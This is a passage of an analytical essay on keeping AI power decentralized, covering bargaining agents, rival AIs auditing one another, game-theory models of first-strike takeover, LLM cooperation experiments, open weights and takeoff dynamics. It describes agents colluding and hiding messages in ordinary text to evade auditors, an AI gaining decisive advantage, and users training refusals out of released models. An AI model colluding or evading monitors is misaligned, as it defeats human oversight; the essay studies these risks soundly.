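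*Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research group Forethought, gives another reason to want many bargainers. Many people care about causes that few would fund alone. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on curing malaria at one cent. Nobody would spend their own dollar on it. But if 1,000 people agree to pay a dollar each, each gets what they consider $10 worth of good for $1. Among ten people, the same deal would bring each only 10 cents' worth, so they would refuse. Spreading power therefore favors shared causes if someone can organize the payments, for instance through taxes. Because of this need for organization, Forethought warns against highly fragmented governance. Its argument supports many people sharing power under common institutions more than it supports many sovereign powers.

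Krier's plan is weakest where people can hide the lowest price they would accept. Suppose a developer needs ten homeowners to agree to a building. Nine would accept $10,000 each, and the tenth would accept no less than $30,000. Krier suggests that each owner privately enter a minimum and that all receive one common price, which is meant to stop anyone from gaining by exaggerating. The tenth owner can still gain, because a price that satisfies everyone has to meet the highest minimum. If he claims $40,000 and the developer can afford it, he receives an extra $10,000. Faster negotiation doesn't help, because nobody else can see his true minimum. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that for a single buyer and seller with private values, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Krier's better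 remedy is a tax on the price people claim. At 1% a year, an owner who claimed $10 million would pay $100,000 annually. That discourages bluffing, but it also taxes owners who aren't bluffing, such as a widow who would refuse any ordinary sum to leave her home.

Coalitions are another difficulty. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts an objection that private bargaining among three or more parties may never settle. Suppose any two of three firms can split $300 by agreeing. A and B take $150 each. C, who has nothing, offers A $200 and keeps $100. B then offers C $150. This can continue indefinitely because the firm left out can always offer one of the others a better deal. Coase replied that such examples hadn't changed his views, and real negotiations do usually end. But they end partly because talking is slow and expensive, which it wouldn't be for Krier's agents. The agents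 would need rules about who may reopen a deal and when.

Krier himself accepts several limits. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and a poor farmer may sell clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Krier leaves such choices to law and democratic politics, and he suggests public vouchers so that poor people have capable agents too. He also thinks the state is still needed, because courts must enforce the truck's agreement to pay and police must stop someone who wants to release a pathogen and has no interest in bargaining. He concedes that no outside enforcer can hold a government to its own promises, although open records and automated audits would make cheating riskier. No court can compel rival states, so their agreements last only if each side keeps finding it worthwhile to honor them.

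### Rivals that inform on one another

David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, wants competing AIs to hold one another to account. In his WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul* (2023), he argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful people: making them answer to rivals, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets. In his blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complains that nearly everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, a spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine. He thinks all three lead to disaster. A blob that copies itself everywhere, for example, leaves nobody in particular to blame.

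Brin proposes making AIs separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Any AI above a certain level of ability would keep a "soul kernel", a kind of identity record, in a specific piece of hardware, though it could work anywhere. Customers and rival AIs could contact that hardware to confirm who they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with an AI that failed the check. Weaker AIs would need a registered one to vouch for them. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct might earn extra memory or processing power.

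The refusal to do business is the most practical part, because it doesn't need a regulator who can keep up with the AIs. Web browsers already do something similar when they warn people about sites whose certificates they can't verify. The rewards are more of a problem, because an AI that is slightly better at catching rivals would win more computing power, which would make it better still and reduce the equality that Brin wants. Rewards for accusations also encourage false ones. If people can't follow the evidence, they will have to rely on other AIs to judge it, and Brin declines to say how such a court would work. His scheme also assumes that the AIs would rather denounce each other than join forces, which is disputed.

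### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to work out when rivals will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

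Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when the player is impatient or the game may soon end. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1−δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both by (1−δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. This requires δ ≥ 0.5, so the player must give the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

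That calculation assumes that the victim can hit back. Now suppose a surprise defection has a probability q of winning permanent dominance, which pays 5 in every round. An attack that disabled the other side's computers for good might do this. Otherwise the game goes on as before. The value of defecting becomes 5q/(1−δ) + (1−q)(5 + δ/(1−δ)), and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ 1/(2(1−q)).

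| Chance that an attack is final (q) | Discount factor needed | Discount factor needed if a failed attacker gets 0 afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | unreachable | 0.80 |

At q = 0.5, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperating yields a certain 3 per round. An attacker collects 5 in the opening round, and then a single coin flip decides whether it gets 5 or 1 in every later round, which also averages 3. Cooperation therefore depends on attacks rarely being final. The defenses Buterin wants, such as secure software and spare power supplies, support cooperative AI because they lower q. Missile submarines do the same for nuclear states, since they can retaliate after a surprise attack.

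The last column of the table shows how institutions can help. If other countries cut off a failed attacker so thoroughly that it gets 0 from then on, cooperation survives at higher values of q, up to 0.6. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that each player trusts the other to cooperate. A player who suspects an attack is coming may strike first, since the loser gets nothing forever. The value of q might also change during a fast takeoff, when a few months of progress could turn a survivable attack into a final one.

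### What language models do in these games

Researchers have tried such games on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2024, Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents share a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together they can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but catching more soon empties the lake. Even the best model sustained the shared resource for the whole run less than 54% of the time. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to one another, and better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

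In the same year, Vallinder and Hughes had agents donate to one another, with each gift doubling in value for the recipient. Agents could see how their partners had recently behaved, and the more successful ones carried over into the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate far better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o did worst. When agents could give up resources to punish one another, only the Claude groups made good use of the option. Results also differed between runs of the same model.

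The experiment closest to the calculation above is in Payne and Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A 75% chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.25, too low to make cooperation worthwhile. Google's Gemini models adapted to such conditions and exploited trusting opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly among hostile players. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

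More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave each player 100 points to keep or to put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time. In a single round, a selfish player does best by keeping the points, so o1 hadn't made a mistake. But models may become less generous as they get better at calculating, and would then need institutions that reward cooperation.

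These results are weak evidence of how powerful agents would behave. The stakes were imaginary, the models were probably trained on many textbook discussions of such games, and none of them is near the frontier in late 2026. The experiments also didn't let one agent permanently disable another, which is the possibility that matters most for a balance of power. A more realistic test may come from Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in California. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced a live trial there with people and their agents, and noted that most earlier experiments on agent cooperation were run in synthetic environments.

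### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers including Krier, sort the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when two rescue drones each leave a swimmer to the other. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a deal that would have helped them both. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, for instance as sellers who should be undercutting each other.

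Errors can also build up as work passes between agents. If ten agents handle a job in turn and each is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. Testing the agents one at a time would make the system look much safer than it is.

Hammond and colleagues point out that making every agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things. It could even make conflict worse. Krier trusts the market to reward agents that serve their users well, but a user arguing with a neighbor over a fence may think an agent that never gives way serves him best. If both neighbors buy such agents, the fence doesn't get built. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of selection pressure among their risk factors.

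Hammond and colleagues are also wary of commitment, the capacity that seemed most valuable between great powers. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, such as leaking a rival's data unless the rival pays. Two agents that have locked themselves into opposite demands can't back down even after both see the mistake. They suggest keeping humans involved and limiting how firmly agents can commit themselves. That would make threats less dangerous but some promises less believable.

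Preventing collusion may require giving up some cooperation, because an agent that can build trust with a trading partner can also build it with a rival it is supposed to report. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion, cites work on agents that hide messages in ordinary text and agents that divide markets between them. Krier and Brin want agents to have lasting identities or reputations, and cooperation in the repeated game also depends on players remembering what happened. Yet Drexler lists repeated decisions, shared histories and actions that everyone can observe among the conditions that make collusion easier.

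One way around this would be to have different agents do the trading and the auditing. Trading agents would keep their names and reputations, while auditing agents would come from several developers, have no memory of earlier cases and see only one case each. But an auditor without a memory has no reputation to protect, so people would have to test it, for example by planting offenses and counting how many it reports.

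## Proposals to spread ownership of AI, and whether the leader's advantage stays small

Personal agents and rival auditors spread power only if many people have capable AI of their own. OpenAI began as an attempt to give it to them. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11 as a nonprofit that would treat AI as an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the website a day later with the ending "as is possible safely", and within weeks the founders were relying on the word "safely".

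### The exchange of 2015

The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used their work. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the few who aren't. He expected that a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor, but thought nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than everything else.

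Scott Alexander objected six days after OpenAI's launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines that people in the 1920s, afraid of an atomic monopoly, discover how to make a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. They mail the plans to every household, which predictably ends in disaster.

His main argument is that openness lets the most careless capable person decide how fast everyone goes. In his example, Dr. Good knows that AI could escape human control and wants years to test it, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it the same day.

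Alexander also doubted that many AIs would have time to balance one another. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to produce people with nuclear weapons. If AI passed through the range of human intelligence as abruptly, he argued, sharing early versions would achieve little. He added that people discussing who would "use" such an AI were assuming that somebody could control it.

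He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, in which case the main question would be who owned it. Even then, he rated the danger of concentrated ownership much lower than the founders did, because he trusted the government to break up or regulate any company that grew too strong. This trust in government is the weakest part of the essay, because the government might notice too late or become the owner itself.

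Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large computing resources. This is a fair answer if Dr. Amoral works alone in a basement, but not if he runs a large company. The need for computing resources also counts against Altman's hope, because people who have the plans but not the computers can't build the AIs that would restrain a bad actor.

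### What became of the plan

The founders quickly conceded part of the argument. On January 2, 2016, someone sent Musk the essay and asked for his counterarguments, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, replied within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument accurately and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that openness helped with recruiting for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

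The hope for balance lasted longer than the promise of openness. In March 2016 another OpenAI founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in a draft statement for a magazine's fact-checker that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Only five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious.

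OpenAI (2024) explains that in early 2017 its founders calculated how much computing human-level AI might take and concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion in the end. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take investment, but Musk wanted majority ownership and control of it. The others refused, saying that no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI, and he left in February 2018.

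In 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, whose stake was then worth $130 billion. Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its original mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed the case (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI*, 2026). This finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted lawfully (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk said he would appeal.

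The cost of computing explains more of what happened than the promises at the center of the lawsuit. An organization founded to spread AI found that it could build AI only by concentrating an enormous amount of capital. Anyone with a similar plan today faces the same problem.

### Spreading the models

Different people can own or control each part of an AI system: the trained model, the computers that train it, the machines that run it, the data, and the decisions about its use. So a system can be partly open. Viktoriya Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about code, data, safety techniques and other things as separate choices. He judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the later effects complex.

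Open-weight releases give other people a copy of the trained model. A developer pays for the training and then publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned. Anyone with suitable machines can run and modify the model, and can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. Meta and several Chinese companies have published such models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025.

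Releasing a model's weights permanently is risky because users can train its refusals out and the developer can't recall the copies. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the standard case for centralized AI is that someone could still press a kill switch if it came to that. Nobody can shut down a model whose weights have been copied onto thousands of hard drives. Releasing weights also doesn't spread the ability to build the next model, so the public still depends on a few companies continuing to give their models away.

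Some companies also want to spread out the training by linking computers over the internet, but sending data between them is slow. In an ordinary training run, many chips in one building each work on different examples and pool their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the corrections take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection that carries one gigabit per second needs 160 seconds to send that much. If a step takes five seconds to compute, the machines would spend 97% of their time waiting.

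The usual solution is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy for, say, 100 steps and then shares only the overall change, compressed to one byte per parameter. The machines then compute for 500 seconds and send for 80, so they wait only 14% of the time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, but in practice the model still learns well.

Prime Intellect, an American startup, used this approach in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 on machines from 30 contributors on three continents. Nous Research, a similar company, began training a 40-billion-parameter model over its own network in 2025. These are real achievements, but small compared with the work of the leading laboratories. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data, so INTELLECT-1, which learned from a trillion fragments,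 took about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4, released twenty months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵, some 350 times as many.

Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that training over the internet was technically feasible and growing quickly, but still about a thousand times smaller than training at the frontier. To match a large company, a network of contributors would have to assemble as many advanced chips, and the company can use the same methods to link its own data centers. Most contributors to these projects run expensive servers with the same chips everyone else uses, not spare laptops.

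### Spreading use, data and decisions

When an AI assistant runs on its owner's machine, no company can read the requests or cut off the service. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had bought a laptop with a graphics chip partly to run AI locally. A machine's memory limits the size of the model it can run. At four bits per parameter, which slightly reduces accuracy, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes. Several open-weight models are about that large, so few people can run them at home, although anyone may download them.

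This matters for the bargaining Krier imagines. Someone who negotiates through a small local model keeps their privacy, but they are at a disadvantage if the company on the other side uses the best model available.

Buterin also wants people to be able to change a platform's interface without leaving the platform. He told ForkLog that platforms make their money mainly from a monopoly on the interface, and that compatible alternatives would undermine this monopoly. For example, an assistant running on a user's own device could show a social network's posts in the order the user chose. He also wants every serious project to plan how to keep power from concentrating inside it, just as it plans how to make money.

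Public AI means models that governments or universities pay for and publish. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call for government-funded open models as an alternative to corporate ones in *Counterweights and Complementarities*. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released such a model, Apertus, with its weights, code and an account of its data. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments. That implies about 6 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier.

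A rich country can therefore stay fairly close to the frontier without a large AI company, but it will have to keep paying to do so. Public ownership gives control to a government or a university, which may care less about profit than a company does but can be just as secretive. It contributes more to a balance of power when many countries do it than when only one does.

Data is another source of power. When OpenAI launched, Lawrence (2015) warned in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that open algorithms were only a first step. Li and colleagues suggest data cooperatives, whose members pool their data, decide together who may train on it, and share the payment. One patient's records are worth almost nothing to a developer, but a cooperative of a million patients could set conditions. A cooperative has less power over data that companies collected years ago, and a member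 who leaves can't remove the influence of their data from a model already trained on it. Li and colleagues see blockchains as a way to run such schemes, but admit that using one doesn't guarantee decentralization.

The power to make decisions is harder to spread, because people can't copy it like a file. *Plurality* (2024) offers the fullest set of proposals. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote it with a large group of online contributors. Weyl and Tang want power to rest with many overlapping groups, such as towns, unions, churches and professions, and want technology that helps these groups work together while remaining different. They reject both rule by experts with powerful AI and a world of isolated individuals who trade in cryptocurrency.

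Their best evidence comes from Taiwan. When Uber's arrival set off a dispute in 2015, the public debated it on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on those of others. Nobody can reply, so it is hard to start a fight. The software sorts people into groups that vote alike and highlights the statements that win support in all of them. Uber's users and taxi drivers turned out to agree on matters such as insurance, and the government used these points of agreement in its new rules. (Community Notes on X, which Buterin admires, selects its notes in a similar way.)

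Weyl and Tang also favor quadratic voting, in which voters spend credits equal to the square of the number of votes they cast on a question. One vote takes 1 credit and two take 4, so a voter with 100 credits can cast one vote on each of 100 questions or ten votes on a single question. People who care strongly about a question can cast more votes on it, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. The public could use either method to decide which requests an AI should refuse.

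The Taiwanese government had the legal authority to turn the result into rules for Uber. Few governments have that authority over a foreign AI company, and a company that asks for the public's views can ignore them.

### What stays concentrated

None of these proposals does much about the concentration in chips and data centers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. A few companies own most of the large data centers.

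Equal access to a model therefore doesn't mean equal power. Suppose a company with a million chips and a public network with ten thousand both have the same model. The company can run a hundred times as many copies. If the copies work on defending software, the company will find about a hundred times as many flaws. If they work on AI research, it will probably have a better model before long. Spreading computing power would take public data centers or limits on how much one owner may hold, which cost far more than publishing a model.

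So these proposals could, at best, keep a group of followers close behind the leaders. Whether that is enough depends on how growth affects the leaders' advantage.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

If the two AIs that start with capabilities of 1 and 1.1 both grow exponentially (dx/dt = x), the leader stays 10% ahead forever.

Under the faster growth that worries Buterin, dx/dt = x², an AI that starts at x₀ has at time t a capability of

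x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.17 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

For most of the period, the gap between the leader and the follower hardly seems to change. Then, in the last tenth of a unit of time, the leader goes from less than twice the follower's capability to eleven times. If the unit is a year, the follower stays only 33 days behind throughout. Someone who measured the gap at t = 0.5 would have concluded that the market was healthy and competitive.

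The formula reaches infinity at t = 0.91, which is impossible for a real system, so something must stop the process earlier. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on how long one round of improvement takes, from an AI to the better AI it helps to build. Growth can keep accelerating only while the rounds get shorter. Training runs and chip factories need some minimum time, so the rounds eventually stop getting shorter, and growth probably becomes steady again. The ratio between leader and follower would then stay at the level it had reached, for example 11, rather than shrink.

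Growth may also be slower than exponential. If it is proportional to the square root of capability, the leader is at 36.6 when the follower reaches 36, so its original 10% lead has shrunk to less than 2%. Millidge (2026) expects something closer to this. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware is slow to expand, and that rivals are close enough to catch up before anyone can pull far ahead. He thinks weaker AIs would also form coalitions against one that was getting too strong. In this model, where capability x grows as dx/dt = xᵖ, the percentage lead widens if p is above 1 and shrinks if p is below 1, but nobody has measured p.

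### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Its estimates were about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. The gap is smaller than the year or two that Alexander assumed in 2025, which is good news for people who want a balance. How much four months is worth depends on how quickly AI is improving. Suppose that some useful quantity, such as the amount of research an AI can do, doubles at a steady rate:

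| Doubling time | What a four-month lead is worth |
| --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.26 times as much |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times |

The same lag could be a minor inconvenience or a hopeless defeat. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead was enough.

The leading companies are also close to one another. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Each model was arguably the best at something. The lead changes so often that no company seems to be pulling far ahead, although the table above shows why this is only modestly reassuring.

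These figures may understate the gap. They come from benchmarks, and a developer can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. An average can also hide a longer lag on particular tasks, such as hacking. The figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. If a company uses a model internally for four months before release, and open-weight developers need four more to match it, the public is eight months behind the company. With a four-month doubling time, the gap is a factor of four rather than two.

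The lag also depends on whether leaders release their best models. Followers learn from the leaders' products, partly by training their own models on the answers those products give. A company that kept its best model for its own research would deprive followers of that help just when its lead began to matter.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The accelerating case requires AI to speed up AI research, and by more with each generation. The first requirement is well established. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to make one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Later systems do a much larger part of a laboratory's work.

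In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code, but that doesn't mean Google was making products a quarter faster. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long steps, and AI does some of them instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does 50 steps, the project goes twice as fast. If it does 90, the project goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99, a hundred times. Most of the speedup comes as AI's share of the work approaches 100%, so seeing little acceleration at 50% isn't a reason to expect little at 99%.

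The shortage of chips for experiments limits how much faster research can go. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers could only triple its speed, unless they also got more out of the same chips, which Alexander expects they would. The shortage is one of the better arguments against a runaway lead, but it also favors whoever owns the most chips.

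People aren't reliable judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about current ones. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to prefer outside measurements to a laboratory's own ratings.

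Better evidence for dx/dt = x² would be a series of doublings, each taking less time than the last because of AI's own contribution. A single speedup could come from more money or more chips, and might be followed by years of steady growth. So the evidence supports faster progress more clearly than it supports dx/dt = x², but it doesn't rule out the equation, because the two look much alike until late.

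### Copying, trade and force

Followers don't have to discover everything for themselves. Suppose the leader has capability x and grows as before, while the follower, at y, also closes part of the gap by copying:

dy/dt = y² + c(x − y).

Here c is the speed of copying. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap changes at the rate (x − y)(x + y − c). The gap shrinks while x + y is less than c and widens after that. With c = 10 and the same starting points, copying cuts the gap from 0.1 to about 0.002 by the time both are near 5. The leader isn't 10% ahead again until its capability is around 10,000. Without copying, the gap widens from the start. This is only a toy model, but it suggests that the speed of copying matters as much as the speed of research.

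Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to national economies. It identifies copying by other countries as the strongest objection to the idea that a leader could keep pulling ahead. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take it apart to learn how it works.

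Blocking all this would require the leading country's government to stop its own companies from selling. Forethought expects strong pressure to allow sales, because even an AI that can design factories needs existing ones, and most of those are abroad. Workers in Germany, for example, might follow an American system's instructions to build better robots with German machines, which would leave the robots and much of the knowledge in Germany.

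Trade makes it even harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States produces 25% of the world's output and cuts itself off, the other 75% can trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or alliance would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. But the United States and its allies already have more than half, and if AI did for America's share what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain's, the United States alone would have about 70%.

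A majority might hesitate to leave the rest behind. If 51 of a hundred equally wealthy people formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who might end up among those 25 has a reason to keep the whole hundred together. Forethought doesn't find this very reassuring, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single government could keep its own country from splitting. It tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It considers a single company less likely to manage this, though still "strikingly plausible".

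A leader could also win through military force, not just economic growth. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition's technology was better, but not unimaginably so. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. If he is right, a follower could lose a war long before the leader produced half of the world's output, and the effects of trade and copying would come too late to help.

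## How written scenarios portray checks without a decisive moment

Growth equations show how large a lead could become, but they leave out how people would respond. Scenario writers try to describe those responses in enough detail that a reader can ask who takes each step and why.

*AI Pathways*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, is the most direct attempt to write out a decentralized future. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, which run to 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful but controllable systems, often narrow ones, that help people without acting much on their own. In the d/acc pathway, many separate groups speed up defensive and privacy-protecting technologies. Erkers, who runs the institute's Existential Hope program, announced the project in August 2025 in *Foresight Institute launches two possible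 future scenarios with AI*, posting as elteerkers (2025). She explained that people kept discussing the same few futures with short timelines or central control, while d/acc had gained supporters but stayed abstract.

Buterin, Weyl and Duettmann contributed to the d/acc pathway through interviews or comments on drafts, as did a vaccine maker and the head of a forecasting website. Foresight Institute points out that being named as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement. But most of them already work on technologies of this kind, so the pathway is a good guide to what supporters hope for but offers little help in judging whether outsiders would believe it.

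### Defense that pays for itself

Electricity is the clearest example of how the d/acc pathway is supposed to work. Communities install microgrids, local networks of solar panels and batteries that stay connected to the main grid but can run alone if it fails. On ordinary days the owners make money by buying power when cheap, selling it when expensive, and helping keep the main grid stable. Software shifts demand between the grid, community batteries and electric cars. The projects that succeed sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it.

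This partly answers Nielsen's complaint that Buterin hadn't explained how to make safety profitable. People in the pathway buy batteries for the income and also get protection against blackouts, so nobody has to buy one out of public spirit.

Using a home battery to earn income leaves less power for blackouts. Suppose a house uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day and its owner pays $15,000 for a battery that stores that much. If power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at noon and 30 cents in the evening, the battery can earn $6 a day and repay its price in about seven years. But by nine at night it may be down to a fifth of its charge, which would power the house for less than five hours if the grid failed. To guarantee a full day of backup, the owner must keep the battery full, and then it earns nothing. Guaranteeing two days would take $30,000 of idle batteries, although the solar panels would help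 in good weather.

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how people could feed themselves after a catastrophe, wrote in a comment on Erkers's announcement that he thinks batteries are currently far too expensive for several days of storage. Compressed air and pumped water are cheaper, but mainly at large scale. This conflicts with decentralization, because a reservoir that stores power for a whole region has one operator and is a single target. He is more hopeful about electric cars. One with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery could run the same house for two days, and its owner has already bought it for driving.

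Petrini and Erkers admit the social consequence, which they call "Resilience Inequality". Rich communities can afford backup power for several days, while poor ones still depend on the grid. This unfairness also affects the balance of power, because someone who wanted to coerce a country could threaten the towns that can't hold out, and their residents would press the government to give in. A public program could pay for backup power in those towns, but then the defense no longer pays for itself.

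The pathway's food system is similar, with local container farms and seed cooperatives supplementing large-scale agriculture so that people can still eat if supplies fail. Denkenberger objects that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. A person eats about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Even if 2% of the electricity for the lamps ended up as food, feeding one person would take 120 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as four of the houses above use. So a container farm couldn't feed many people in normal times, and in a blackout the batteries would have to power it too. Seed cooperatives don't have this problem, but their seeds need a growing season to produce food.

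A less obvious check comes from scientists' careers. In the pathway, scientists divide their work between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, so they depend less on any one institution. This could greatly help expose misconduct, since a researcher with three other sources of income can afford to report her employer. Denkenberger expects most scientists would rather specialize. He is probably right, but a few who can afford to lose a job may be enough, provided they have access to evidence of misconduct.

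### Blackouts with and without an attacker

These passages make it reasonably clear how a community would get through a storm, but much less clear how it would deal with an opponent who studies its defenses and looks for a way around them.

The software that shifts demand between batteries and cars is an obvious target. A car charging at home typically draws about 7 kilowatts, and operators of the continental European grid keep enough power in reserve to cope with a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. An attacker who could switch on 430,000 chargers at once would use up that reserve. The attacker might need only one flaw if most towns had bought the best-selling software, but would need many separate break-ins if every town had a different supplier. Buterin had the same worry about Ethereum when a single program ran most of the network.

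The pathway does contain a possible defense, because a microgrid can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. Whether it could do so during an attack depends on what triggers the disconnection. If the local controller can disconnect on its own, the attack on the main grid doesn't reach the town. If it needs instructions from the central software, the attacker controls the disconnection too. Distributing hardware among many people doesn't guarantee that they control it, so a scenario about decentralization needs to track who controls the hardware as closely as who has it.

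Backup electricity would help people survive a dangerous AI's attack on the grid and make such an attack less likely to be decisive, but it wouldn't stop the AI from trying again or from attacking in ways that have nothing to do with power supplies. Local batteries and seed stores don't remove the need for someone with the authority to find the machines the AI runs on and shut them down.

### A limit on agents

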